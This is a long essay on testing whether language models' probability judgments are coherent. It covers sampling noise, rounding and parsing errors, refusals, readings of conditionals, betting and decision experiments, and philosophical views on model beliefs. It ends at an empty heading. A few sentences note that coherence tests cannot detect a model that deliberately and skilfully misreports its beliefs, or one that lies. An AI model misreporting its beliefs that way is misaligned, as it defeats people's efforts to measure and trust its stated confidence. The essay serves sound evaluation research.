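The probability that such a conditional is true differs from the usual conditional credence. Suppose the credences are 0.5 in rain, 0.4 in wind and 0.3 in both, which is coherent, and that each statement must be either true or false. "Given wind, rain" is then true with probability 0.3, false with probability 0.1 and "neither" with probability 0.6. The usual conditional credence in rain given wind is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. This is higher than the credence in rain, so a tester who used 0.75 in the first condition would find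 a violation where there is none. The researchers skip the division because they want a shift from "true" to "neither" to count as weaker support for P.

For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent. The violations look much less severe when measured by distance to the nearest coherent probabilities. The median distance across models was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for word meanings.

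The rate of exact coherence is so low partly because the conditions tolerate almost no error. The last two conditions together require the probability of "neither" for the conditional to fall in a range only as wide as the probability of "neither" for P, which is usually small because P is a statement the model believes. For every model and subject, at least 98% of pairs fell outside this range. Any small measurement error would have this effect, so the 0.21% rate is a very poor measure of how incoherent the models are.

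The distances may, however, make the models look slightly more coherent than they are. The score is the square root of the average squared change over all nine probabilities, including those that don't need to change. If a repair moved 0.1 from "neither" to "true" for the conditional and changed nothing else, the score would be √(0.02 / 9) = 0.047, less than half the actual correction. The researchers also check one pair at a time and acknowledge that this can't establish whether all of a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Some of the distance may also come from the probes, which they trained separately for single statements and for conditionals. One alternative probe they tried gave larger distances.

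### The choice of events

A score also depends on which questions the tester asks and how many. If the tester gave model 2 another 90 pairs and it answered them all coherently, its mean absolute gap would fall from 0.05 to 0.005 and its violation rate from 10% to 1%. Its largest gap, arbitrage profit and total squared distance would stay the same. If the new pairs instead had the same mix of good and bad answers as the old ones, the mean absolute gap and violation rate would stay the same, and the total squared distance would be ten times as large.

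Dividing a total distance by the number of events, a normalization that Hess and Levine discuss, makes tests of different lengths easier to compare. It doesn't remove the effect of how the events are related. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to each item on a full list of mutually exclusive alternatives:

| Alternatives | Sum of the credences | Change needed per credence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
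| 10 | 5 | 0.40 |

The model does the same thing every time, but it looks perfectly coherent in a test with two alternatives and very incoherent in a test with ten.

The opposite effect can also occur. Closing a gap of 0.1 between a statement and its negation requires changing each credence by 0.05. Closing the same gap in the addition rule, which involves four credences, requires changing each by only 0.025, and correcting ten alternatives that add up to 1.1 requires changing each by only 0.01. If a model has an average gap of 0.1 on every check, a score based on gaps will be the same for all of them, while a score based on the change per credence will be lower for checks with more credences.

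There may be no measure without such drawbacks. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, argue that no inconsistency measure can have all the properties other researchers had proposed. The safest way to compare models is to give them all the same questions and publish the individual answers, so that other researchers can calculate whichever score they need.

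## Errors that come from reading credences off generated text

All these scores depend on credences that a tester extracts from text. The tester may count how often a model answers yes, search a reply for a number, or write a condition into a prompt. Each of these steps can make coherent credences look incoherent, and some can also hide incoherence.

### Sampling noise

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and that its yes/no answers match these credences. A tester puts each question to it 16 times in fresh sessions. The number of yes answers varies like the number of heads in 16 coin flips, so the two shares rarely add up to exactly 1. For a credence p and n answers, the share of yes answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The expected complement error follows in three steps:

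1. Each share has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 16 = 0.0156.
2. The two sets of answers are independent, so the variance of the sum is 0.0312.
3. The sum is 1 on average, so its variance is also the expected squared gap.

This perfectly coherent model therefore gets a complement score of 0.031, the same as a model whose answers always add up to 1.18. (Betz and Richardson's small models don't have this problem, because their credences are token probabilities, which the model computes exactly.)

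Noise affects tests of order even more. Suppose the credence in statement A must not exceed the credence in statement B, and the model's credence in both is 0.7, which is allowed. If each credence is estimated from 16 answers, the estimate for A will be higher by chance 42% of the time, which looks like a violation. The two estimates tie with probability 0.153, the sum of the squared probabilities of each count from 0 to 16. By symmetry, A's estimate is higher in half of the remaining cases, so the probability of an apparent violation is (1 − 0.153) / 2.

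Collecting more answers raises the violation rate, to 49% with 1,000 answers per question, because ties become rare. But the average size of a violation, counting non-violations as 0, falls from about 0.065 to 0.008. A violation rate for an order test therefore means little unless the tester sets a minimum size for a violation.

Scores that use a maximum are biased upwards. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common answer's share of 16 samples averages 0.60, not 0.50. This bias disappears when the model always gives the same answer. Matta and colleagues' monotonicity test compares such maxima. The full two-step question probably gets more varied answers than its second step, so the bias tends to create violations. The test's one-sided score adds to the problem, because noise can only raise it.

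Matta and colleagues argue that noise doesn't explain the violations they found. When they went from 4 to 16 samples per question, calibration error fell by 22%, but the difference in confidence between wordings of the same question rose by 16%. This doesn't rule out noise, because the most common answer's share can't be lower than 1/4 with 4 samples but can be as low as 1/16 with 16, which leaves more room for two wordings to differ even as the noise shrinks. The comparison also measures differences between wordings, not order violations.

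### Subtracting the noise

To remove the bias from a squared score on sampled shares, the tester subtracts each share's estimated variance from the squared gap. For a share s from n samples, s(1 − s)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of that variance. Suppose a model answers yes to "rain" 9 times out of 16 and to "no rain" 10 times out of 16. The shares add up to 1.1875, so the squared gap is 0.035. The estimated variances add up to 0.032, which leaves a corrected score of 0.003. Some pairs will have negative corrected scores. The tester should include these in the average unchanged, because replacing them with 0 would bring the bias back.

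Stated probabilities have no such variance formula, so the tester has to repeat the questions to estimate the variance. Potash used the variance between his three wordings of an item. Averaging over three wordings leaves a third of that variance, so he subtracted a third. On his log-odds scale, the remaining misfit was 0.11 for GLM 5.3 and 0.28 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without the subtraction, the figures would have been about 0.33 and 0.40, making the two models look much more alike. The estimates are rough, since they come from 83 cases and their 95% intervals overlap. He also used each wording only once, so his noise estimate includes any real effect of the wording. A tester who counts sensitivity to wording as incoherence should repeat identical prompts instead.

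Absolute differences also need a noise floor. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested whether small models change their stated probability of an event when the prompt adds the costs of acting on it. They compared one answer given with the costs to the average of five given without them. If the costs have no effect, the average absolute difference is still

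√(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of single answers with and without the costs. If both are 0.10, the floor is 0.087. Yamin and colleagues warn that this figure is a reference and that subtracting it can't recover the true shift. Running a model at temperature 0 would remove the noise, but they point out that users of commercial models often can't set the temperature.

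For more complicated scores, a tester can simulate a coherent model:

1. Find the coherent credences closest to the measured ones.
2. Draw as many simulated answers from them as the real test collected.
3. Calculate the score exactly as for the real answers, including any maxima.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. If the real score is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, noise is an unlikely explanation.

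For order tests, simulating from the measured shares makes chance violations look rarer than they are, because noise has already spread those shares apart. It is safer to simulate equal credences for every pair, since chance violations are most common when the credences are equal.

### Rounding and parsing

People often round probabilities. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), listeners treat multiples of 5 as round, approximate numbers. Language models do something similar. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 for ratings from 0 to 100. The models' ratings clustered around a few values, whereas human ratings of the same statements were spread out.

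Rounding alone can break the axioms. If three exclusive outcomes are equally likely and a model rounds each credence to the nearest 0.05, it gives 0.35 three times, which adds up to 1.05. Repeating the questions doesn't reveal the cause, because the model rounds the same way each time. A negation test usually misses it as well, since 0.33 and 0.67 become 0.35 and 0.65, which still add up to 1. The rounded answers are incoherent as betting prices, but rounding the simulated model's credences to the same values before scoring them shows how much of the misfit is due to rounding.

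Larger errors occur when a program extracts the wrong number. Matta and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 1. If a reply wasn't a bare number, their program looked for one after the word "Probability" and otherwise took the first number it found. It discarded values above 1, so "85%" would be discarded, but "1%" would become a credence of 1. A few replies like "1%" could make a cautious model look certain of several incompatible answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, a reply of "0.8" that meant 80% can be read as less than 1%.

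A parser can also pick the wrong number because some models give the answer first and then an explanation full of other numbers, while others put the answer last. When Potash applied one set of parsing rules to all his saved replies, 125 of Claude Haiku 5.5's 1,890 values changed, or about 7%. He checked each change by hand, which he could do only because he had kept the full replies, and this is a good reason for every tester to keep them.

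The answer options also affect the level of the credences. Mohammad and Hasan found that the small model Phi-2's token probabilities of "yes" to a statement and to its negation added up to 1.164 on average. The sum fell to 1.082 with the options "True" and "False", and to 1.043 with "Entailed" and "Refuted", which reduced the excess over 1 by about three quarters. The ranking of their four models stayed the same.

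### Refusals and answers of "no" to both questions

Suppose a tester asks a model two questions 16 times each. To "Will it rain?" it answers yes 8 times and no twice, and refuses 6 times. To "Will it stay dry?" it answers yes 8 times and no 8 times. If the tester drops the refusals, the shares of yes answers are 0.8 and 0.5, which add up to 1.3. If she keeps the refusals in the total, both shares are 0.5, and the model looks coherent.

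Retrying until the model gives an answer has the same effect as dropping the refusals. Neither treatment is correct in general, because a refusal doesn't show which answer the model would have given. A tester can calculate the score twice, counting every refusal as a yes and then as a no, and report both results. In this example, the share for rain could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.875, so the pair provides no evidence of incoherence.

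A model can also avoid a violation by answering "no" to both a statement and its negation. Mohammad and Hasan gave four small models 204 logic exercises, asking whether a conclusion followed from the premises and, separately, whether its negation did. Their violation score measures only how far the sum of the two "yes" probabilities rises above 1. The last column below, derived from their averages, also measures how far the sum falls below 1.

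| Model | Mean sum | One-sided violation | Mean absolute gap from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 0.195 | 0.226 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.674 | 0.166 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.115 | 0.025 | 0.935 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.698 | 0.698 | 0.698 |

Qwen2.5-3B has the best one-sided score and the worst two-sided score. It gave a clear verdict of true or false on only 7.4% of the exercises, so Mohammad and Hasan call its coherence vacuous and recommend reporting how often a model gives a clear verdict.

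The recommendation is good, but the diagnosis is doubtful. In 62 of the exercises, neither the conclusion nor its negation follows, so the correct answer to both questions is "no" and the correct sum is 0. Over all 204 exercises, the correct sum averages 0.70. Qwen2.5-3B answered that almost nothing follows from the premises, which is coherent but usually wrong. It didn't withhold an answer, because the method divides all the probability between "yes" and "no", so a low "yes" is a high "no". A better test of coherence would ask how likely the conclusion is to be true, and then ask the same about its negation. Those two credences must add up to 1, so the tester can penalise sums above or below 1.

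### Three readings of "given B"

A tester who writes "given B" wants the model to suppose that B is true. The model may instead treat B as new information, or as a claim by the user, who could be mistaken.

The last reading can explain a failure of reflexivity, the rule that P(A | A) = 1. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 in rain in Oslo, and the prompt states that it is raining there. If users write this on 90% of rainy occasions and 10% of dry ones, a model that updates correctly multiplies its odds on rain by 9, from 0.25 to 2.25, and reaches a credence of 0.69. The triple still adds 0.095 to the reflexivity score, because 0.69 is the model's credence in rain given that a user says it is raining, rather than given that it is raining.

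This excuse doesn't apply to Betz and Richardson's small models. Their training texts never contradict themselves, so even a model that treats the condition as an author's claim should give it a credence of 1 when it recurs.

*Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments in which supposing B changed people's judgments of A less than learning B did. If language models show the same difference, a tester who writes "suppose" in one prompt and "you have learned" in another may find a violation of conditionalization that depends on the wording. Potash avoided mixing the two by writing every condition as something the model learns "from a completely reliable check", but he didn't test whether "assume" would have given the same results.

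Supposition also comes in two kinds, which Eva, Shear and Fitelson call indicative and subjunctive in *Four Approaches to Supposition*. *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition* discusses an example by the philosopher James Joyce, in which one supposes that Shakespeare didn't write Hamlet. If he didn't write it, someone else did (indicative), but if he hadn't written it, probably nobody would have (subjunctive). Only indicative supposition corresponds to P(A | B).

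Models sometimes confuse P(A | B) with the probability of A if someone intervened to make B true. One of Potash's items describes 300 batteries from two production lines, where technicians used slow charging mostly on one line. The question was how likely a random battery, from either line, would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. The correct answer is 0.605, but DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, the share of slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. It answered every question about the parts of the calculation correctly, so it had apparently given P(A | B) instead of the probability under the intervention.

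A tester can reduce these problems by writing "Suppose that B is in fact true, and treat it as certain" in every prompt. Before testing the model, she can use reflexivity to check whether this wording works, by asking for the credence in B itself under that supposition. An answer well below 1 suggests that the model isn't treating B as certain, so its other answers under B aren't the conditional credences she wanted.

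### The probability of "if B, then A"

When asked "How likely is it that if it is windy, it will rain?", a model may treat the "if" sentence as a statement with its own probability and report that instead of P(rain | wind). In 1976, the philosopher David Lewis proved that no statement's probability can always equal the conditional probability.

Suppose there were such a statement, "if B, then A", and the equality held for every probability function. Take any A and B for which "B and A" and "B and not A" both have positive probability.

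1. By the law of total probability, P(if B, then A) = P(if B, then A | A) × P(A) + P(if B, then A | not A) × P(not A).
2. Supposing A gives a new probability function, for which the equality must also hold. Therefore P(if B, then A | A) = P(A | B and A) = 1.
3. In the same way, P(if B, then A | not A) = P(A | B and not A) = 0.
4. The first line now becomes P(if B, then A) = P(A), so P(A | B) = P(A).

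The assumption therefore implies that conditioning never changes a probability. This is false in the rain and wind example, where P(rain) is 0.5 and P(rain | wind) is 0.75.

A model could answer the "if" question in several other ways. In logic textbooks, "if B, then A" often means "not B, or A", which is false only when it is windy and dry, so its probability in the example is 0.9. A coherent model that used this reading would appear to break the product rule, because 0.9 × 0.4 is 0.36 and its credence in both A and B is 0.3.

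Models also respond to whether B is relevant to A. Orth and colleagues used 144 "if" statements about everyday scenes. In one, "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds wrong even if the TV will almost certainly be working. They asked for the probability of the outcome after "Suppose Mark is wearing socks". Separately, they asked how probable and how acceptable the whole sentence was. In their statistical model, which controlled for the conditional probability, Qwen 2.5 72B rated sentences 0.30 higher when the condition supported the outcome than when it was irrelevant. Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no such effect with the same kind of prompt. These models are old, but the risk is easy to avoid by separating the supposition from the question.

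### Whether different prompts share one credence function

A language model assigns conditional probabilities to text given the text before it, but these are not conditional credences. Orth and colleagues compared the probability a model assigned to an outcome's wording, after a prompt that stated the condition, with the conditional probability the same model gave in words. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.16.

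One objection to the whole method is that the prompt is always part of the condition. If X is the prompt "How likely is rain?" and Y is the prompt "How likely is no rain?", the model's answers give P(rain | X) and P(no rain | Y). The axioms require P(rain | X) and P(no rain | X) to add up to 1, but they don't relate P(rain | X) to P(no rain | Y), so a Popper function can assign 0.7 to P(rain | X) and 0.6 to P(no rain | Y). Prompts also carry information, since people who ask whether a bridge will collapse may have seen a crack. And a model that reasons before answering adds different text to its context each time. On this view, answers from separate sessions give credences under different conditions, so a mismatch between them doesn't show that any of them are incoherent.

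Matta and colleagues reply that separate calls produce separate estimates of quantities in the same space of possibilities. If someone asks a person how likely rain is in one conversation, and how likely rain and cold together are in another, the conjunction rule still applies to the two answers. Matta and colleagues test whether a single credence function could account for a model's answers, without assuming that the model has one.

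The reply also needs the premise that the choice of question carries no information about the weather. Then P(rain | X) and P(rain | Y) both equal P(rain), so the credences must add up to 1. The premise can be false, but we can calculate how much information the choice would have to carry to justify a given pair of credences. Credences of 0.7 in rain given X and 0.6 in no rain given Y imply odds on rain of 2.33 and 0.67. For both to be right, the odds that a user asks the first question instead of the second would have to be 3.5 times as high before a rainy day as before a dry one, which is implausible for an ordinary question about the weather. The objection is therefore strong when prompts differ in informative ways, for example when only one of them mentions a news story, but weak when they differ only in a "not".

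Instructions and earlier answers can matter much more. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to write a long list of answers to one multiple-choice question, drawing each from its own probabilities. The model's own answers contain no new information about the question, so they may shift its probabilities within a single list, but its average probabilities over many lists should stay the same. But the average drifted for about the first five answers and then stabilized. The drift was much smaller when the list started with five answers that the model had given to the plain question.

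Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't express immediately, but the accuracy figures make this hard to accept. On one set of common-sense questions, the answers favoured by the long lists were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% for the plain question. When the lists began with the five starting answers, accuracy returned to 78%. The stable probabilities depend on how the list begins, so stability alone doesn't identify the model's credence. Repeated answers within one conversation are therefore not independent samples.

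### A protocol for a sound test

1. Choose statements whose logical relations hold whatever the model believes about the world. Include at least one check that a model answering 0.5 to everything would fail, such as three exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility.
2. Use the same instructions, date and background in every prompt. State conditions as suppositions to treat as certain, never as "if" sentences, and ask for the credence in each condition under its own supposition.
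3. Put each question in a fresh session and repeat it. With sampled shares near 0.5, bringing the standard deviation of a complement gap down to 0.05 takes 200 answers per question. Stated probabilities usually need far fewer.
4. Ask for a bare number on one scale, save the full replies, and read a random sample of them against the extracted values.
5. Count refusals separately for each type of question, and report the score with every refusal at each extreme.
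6. Run two artificial models through the same program before scoring any real one. A coherent model with known credences should score close to 0 after the noise correction, and the model that always answers 0.5 should fail.
7. Report signed gaps as well as their size, next to the range of scores that the simulated coherent model produced.

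## What a coherence score says about a model's beliefs

Suppose a tester takes all these precautions and a model's measured credences in rain and no rain still add up to 1.2. The model's credences may be incoherent, or they may be a coherent 0.7 and 0.3 that the elicitation method raises to 0.8 and 0.4. A coherence test is therefore a joint test of two hypotheses, that the credences are coherent and that the elicitation method measures them accurately.

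A violation is evidence against the combined assumption that the model's credences are coherent and the elicitation is accurate. How much the tester should then doubt each part depends on how much she trusted each beforehand. Suppose she gives coherent credences a 50% chance and, independently, accurate elicitation an 80% chance. If the answers fit together only when both hold, the chance of a violation is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. After seeing one, she should lower her probability that the credences are coherent from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.17. If she had given accurate elicitation only a 30% chance, the same violation would lower that probability only to 0.41, so she would have learned very little about the credences.

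There are good reasons to distrust measurements of a model's credences. Li and colleagues got much larger misfits from Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities than from its stated probabilities, so the two methods can't both accurately report the same credences. Anyone who uses sampled frequencies also has to assume sampling faithfulness.

Passing a coherence test shows only that a model's answers fit together. A ten-line program that counted past stock returns and printed the frequencies would pass Andrews and Sarkar's test, because a bettor could make no profit from its answers, but nobody would say it had beliefs about the stocks. So a model could pass and still have no credences to report.

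### Credence as readiness to say yes

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define credence in a way that removes much of the ambiguity. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all replies that amount to yes, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". Call this sum as(p), and the matching sum for no ds(p). Their Minimal Assent Connection then gives the credence as

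cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

For example, a model asked about rain might assign a probability of 0.30 to "yes", 0.05 to other ways of agreeing, 0.14 to "no", 0.01 to other ways of denying, and the remaining 0.50 to replies like "I can't predict the weather". Its credence in rain is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7. The suggested practical approximation, which counts only "yes" and "no", gives 0.68.

If a credence simply is this ratio, a tester who calculates it properly can't misreport it, and any violation must lie in the credences. The definition doesn't make violations impossible, because a question about "not p" is a different prompt and may get any answer. (It doesn't work for models that lie, as they acknowledge.)

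They then ask which models ought to be coherent. A toaster isn't irrational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. For them to apply, a system needs beliefs, and what distinguishes beliefs from other representations is that a false one is defective. Someone who imagines being a head chef has made no mistake, but someone who falsely believes it has. A model that has only been through pretraining has the task of predicting text. An internal state that misrepresents the world but helps to predict the text is doing its job, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model has no beliefs and that coherence norms don't bind it. The norms can bind three kinds of model:

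- models fine-tuned with feedback that rewards truthful answers
- models whose internal states respond to perception, for instance through a camera
- models trained on text that somebody selected for being true

Such models are meant to be accurate, and for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are.

By this standard, the norms apply to most chat models, but not to Betz and Richardson's small models or the pretrained models in Imran and colleagues' test of Bayes' theorem. Researchers can still measure how coherent those models are, but a bad score doesn't count as a failure of rationality.

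Hofweber and colleagues note that even fine-tuned models have learned from text that contradicts itself, so an incoherent answer might reflect success at modelling that text. This explains less incoherence than it seems to, because a model that reproduces the mix of opinions in its training text can still be coherent, unless positive and negative wordings lead it to imitate different authors.

They also hold that the norm of Bayesian updating doesn't yet apply to language models, because models without perception have no evidence to update on. This is less convincing, since they count what people learn from each other as evidence, and a prompt can give a model information in the same way.

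### The case for doubting the measurements

Keeling and Street take credences to be real mental states that help to cause behaviour, so we can't settle by definition whether a model has any. They think it plausible that models do. A model that can find its way around a simulated environment from text alone might rely on degrees of confidence about where things are, or on statistical patterns in language. Probes trained on a model's activations can classify statements as true or false better than chance. This is some evidence that the model has attitudes towards those statements, though Keeling and Street point out that the probes would also work if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

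They consider the same ratio as Hofweber and colleagues, the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", but reject it because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express a degree of confidence. Suppose a model gives 0.10 to "yes", 0.02 to "no" and 0.88 to a single hedged reply. The ratio is 0.10 / 0.12 = 0.83 whether that reply is "probably" or "unlikely". Hofweber and colleagues leave hedges out deliberately, so that they can be compared with the model's credences. That aim is sensible, but 0.83 is an absurd credence for a model that nearly always answers "unlikely". A tester can avoid the problem by forcing a yes or no, which Hofweber and colleagues resist because it changes the prompt. The ratio also differs between "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and there is no reason to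 treat either wording as the right one.

Keeling and Street object to treating a model's stated probability as its credence, because the model draws each reply at random and a single reply can miss the credence. Repeating the question can address this. They find it plausible that a model is about 95% sure if nearly all of 100 replies fall between 93% and 97%. Their more serious objection is that nobody has described a mechanism that would make the replies centre on the credence. Evidence from behaviour can partly make up for this, since it would be odd if the number a model states predicted what it does in other sessions but were unrelated to its credences.

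### Coherence as one requirement among four

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model. One can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering a dollar on either, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter a model's activations far more easily than a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements:

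- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys the probability axioms, stays the same when a sentence is reworded, and extends to combinations such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing text.

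Coherence alone does not show that a model has beliefs, because many things other than belief are coherent. For example, a representation of what is true in some imaginary world would be perfectly coherent. Accuracy alone is not enough either. Some probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Requiring coherence revealed that the probes had picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

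Herrmann and Levinstein also deny that we can infer what a system can do from its training goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least sometimes. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this, since they deny only that truth is the standard for a pretrained model's internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements are more helpful for predicting a model's behaviour, because experimenters can check whether a representation is accurate and whether the model uses it, but not what it is for.

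A tester can also treat coherence as a property of the responses alone, without assuming that the model has beliefs. The test is then no longer a joint one, because it assumes no beliefs that the responses could misreport. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, measure the incoherence of forecasts, and a bettor could collect the arbitrage profit whatever produced those forecasts. This reading is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to use GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts can learn something useful from the fact that the profit reached 0.1% of the stake on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 1% on only 6. But a score read this way gives no reason to expect anything about the model's decisions, so anyone interested in those has to test them separately.

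### Bets against stated beliefs

Pal and colleagues ran such a test with the seven models from their diabetes study. They took open questions from Metaculus that appeared after the models' training data ended, and elicited each model's credence as a stated probability and as a token probability. Then they showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet a limited amount of capital to maximize either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

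Suppose a model has credence p in an event, and a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens costs q, where q is less than p. To maximize its expected money, the model should spend all its capital on tickets. To maximize the expected logarithm of its capital, it should spend a fraction (p − q) / (1 − q) of it, which is a quarter when p is 0.7 and q is 0.6.

For the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting would have been, and further than betting as though every event had a probability of 0.5. The models might have got the bet sizes wrong because the arithmetic is hard, so Pal and colleagues also checked whether the models at least bet on the side their credences favoured. No model did so more than 79% of the time in any condition, and the GPT models did so less than half the time.

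Part of the misfit may come from the instructions, which described the market as fair and free of arbitrage. A model could reasonably take the price as evidence and move its credence towards it. If its credence was 0.7 and the price was 0.6, moving halfway would give it a credence of 0.65, and it should bet less but on the same side. Moving partway towards the price therefore explains bets of the wrong size, but not bets in the wrong direction.

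A rule of betting on whichever outcome has the higher credence, regardless of price, could explain the direction of the models' bets. With a credence of 0.7 in "yes" and a price of 0.8, a model following this rule would buy "yes" when it should buy "no". The directions of the models' bets under the two goals had a correlation of 85% to 90%, so their betting was consistent in that respect. If they followed a rule like this, their credences did guide their bets, but badly. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, though, so they didn't always ignore the price.

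In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they stuck to them. A consistent model should stick to its answers more often when it is more confident. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 with confidence measured by sampling and −0.89 with confidence measured by token probabilities. The two methods lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model acts on its beliefs, so at least one of them doesn't measure the confidence that guides its behaviour.

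### Diagnoses without assumed goals

The betting test requires the model to adopt the goal in the prompt. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that a stated belief should meet whatever goals the model has, if those goals depend only on the decision and the true state. The conditions still apply if the model chooses partly at random, provided it tends towards options it considers better.

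One condition is sufficiency: the model's decision should reveal nothing about the outcome beyond what the stated probability does. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill. If it diagnoses 20 of them as ill and 12 of those are, then 60% of the patients it diagnosed are ill, compared with 22.5% of the rest. The decisions therefore contain information about who is ill that the stated probability leaves out. The other condition is that as the stated probability rises, decisions should shift towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill.

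The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and two sets of simulated cases about children with fever or persistent crying. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. The models gave a probability in one session and made a decision in another, by diagnosing the condition, ruling it out or deferring. The middle column below shows how much adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true state, with 95% intervals. If the stated probability were sufficient, adding the decision would not reduce the error.

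| Model | Fall in prediction error | Tasks where decisions clearly shifted with belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 2 of 4 |

A more sensitive statistical test rejected sufficiency for every model on every task. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't help. Most of the unclear cases in the last column were compatible with the condition, and only Llama on fever clearly violated it.

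Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated beliefs are imperfect but informative summaries, with small discrepancies for the strongest models. However, the sufficiency test may be too strict, because a rational agent would fail it if it had a definite credence but reported it with some noise or rounding. The agent's decision in another session would then carry extra information about that credence, and therefore about the patient. Yamin and colleagues also stress that passing the tests doesn't prove belief, because the tests can't rule out a model that misreports deliberately and skilfully.

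They also tested the law of total probability on the same tasks. The models generally did worse than a statistical baseline, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. Coherence among credences and agreement between credences and decisions are therefore separate properties, and a score for one doesn't measure the other.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* deals with noise by treating every answer as an imperfect sign of one hidden number. For each of 500 cases in three subjects (kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and social science experiments), the researchers collected three probability judgments and 13 decisions. They inferred the hidden number from some of these answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but weaker models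 were much less predictable.

Some decisions were the same problem in different words. A bet that gains 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't is worth taking when 2p − (1 − p) is above 0, or when p is above 1/3. Other wordings stated the 1/3 threshold outright or said that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often bet only at higher probabilities, but the differences between wordings had largely disappeared in the strongest models. This is better evidence of a belief that guides decisions than the older betting results, and it comes from newer models such as GPT-5.6 Terra. But each case concerns a single event, so the experiment tests whether a model's hidden number guides its decisions, not whether its numbers for different events are coherent. A model could have a hidden number of 0.8 for "this player is the werewolf" and 0.8 for "this player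 is not" and be equally predictable on both.

### How much coherence a belief needs

People in Imannezhad and colleagues' election study also broke the axioms, and nobody concludes that they had no beliefs about the election. Herrmann and Levinstein say that people are coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful, and that the same should go for models. Wilder, who worked on both studies of decisions, argues that we need some normative standard because any behaviour makes sense if we attribute strange enough beliefs to the agent. On this view, the axioms are a standard for interpreting an agent, and an agent can break them and still have beliefs.

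How coherent a model's answers need to be depends on what the attributed belief is supposed to predict. If a model gives 0.7 to rain and 0.4 to no rain, the first answer puts the probability of rain at 0.7 and the second puts it at 0.6. We can attribute a credence in that range and predict that the model will recommend an umbrella if the threshold for doing so is 0.5 and won't if it is 0.8. Only thresholds between 0.6 and 0.7 are in doubt. If the model gives 0.9 to both, the range runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and the attributed credence predicts the recommendation only for thresholds outside that range.

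Incoherent probabilities cast little doubt on whether people have beliefs, because we have plenty of other evidence that they do. We have less other evidence for language models, so the probabilities they give matter more. The human-like errors that Zhu and Griffiths found don't make up for this, since a model trained on human writing could reproduce human errors without having human-like beliefs.

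What a coherence score says about beliefs also depends on who holds them. Wilder asks whether the believer is the model, the model with a particular system prompt, or the model with a whole conversation behind it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, two models reasoned about the same case several times and stated probabilities after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in those probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. If each session is a separate believer, a probability of 0.7 for rain in one session and 0.6 for no rain in another is a disagreement between believers, not an incoherent belief.

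This defence can be tested, because an average of coherent credences is itself coherent. If the credences in each session are coherent and merely differ between sessions, the average answers should obey the axioms, provided the question doesn't influence which credences a session has. Differences between sessions can't explain misfit that remains after averaging, and most of GPT-OSS-120B's misfit on the stock questions does remain.

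### Better beliefs or better reports

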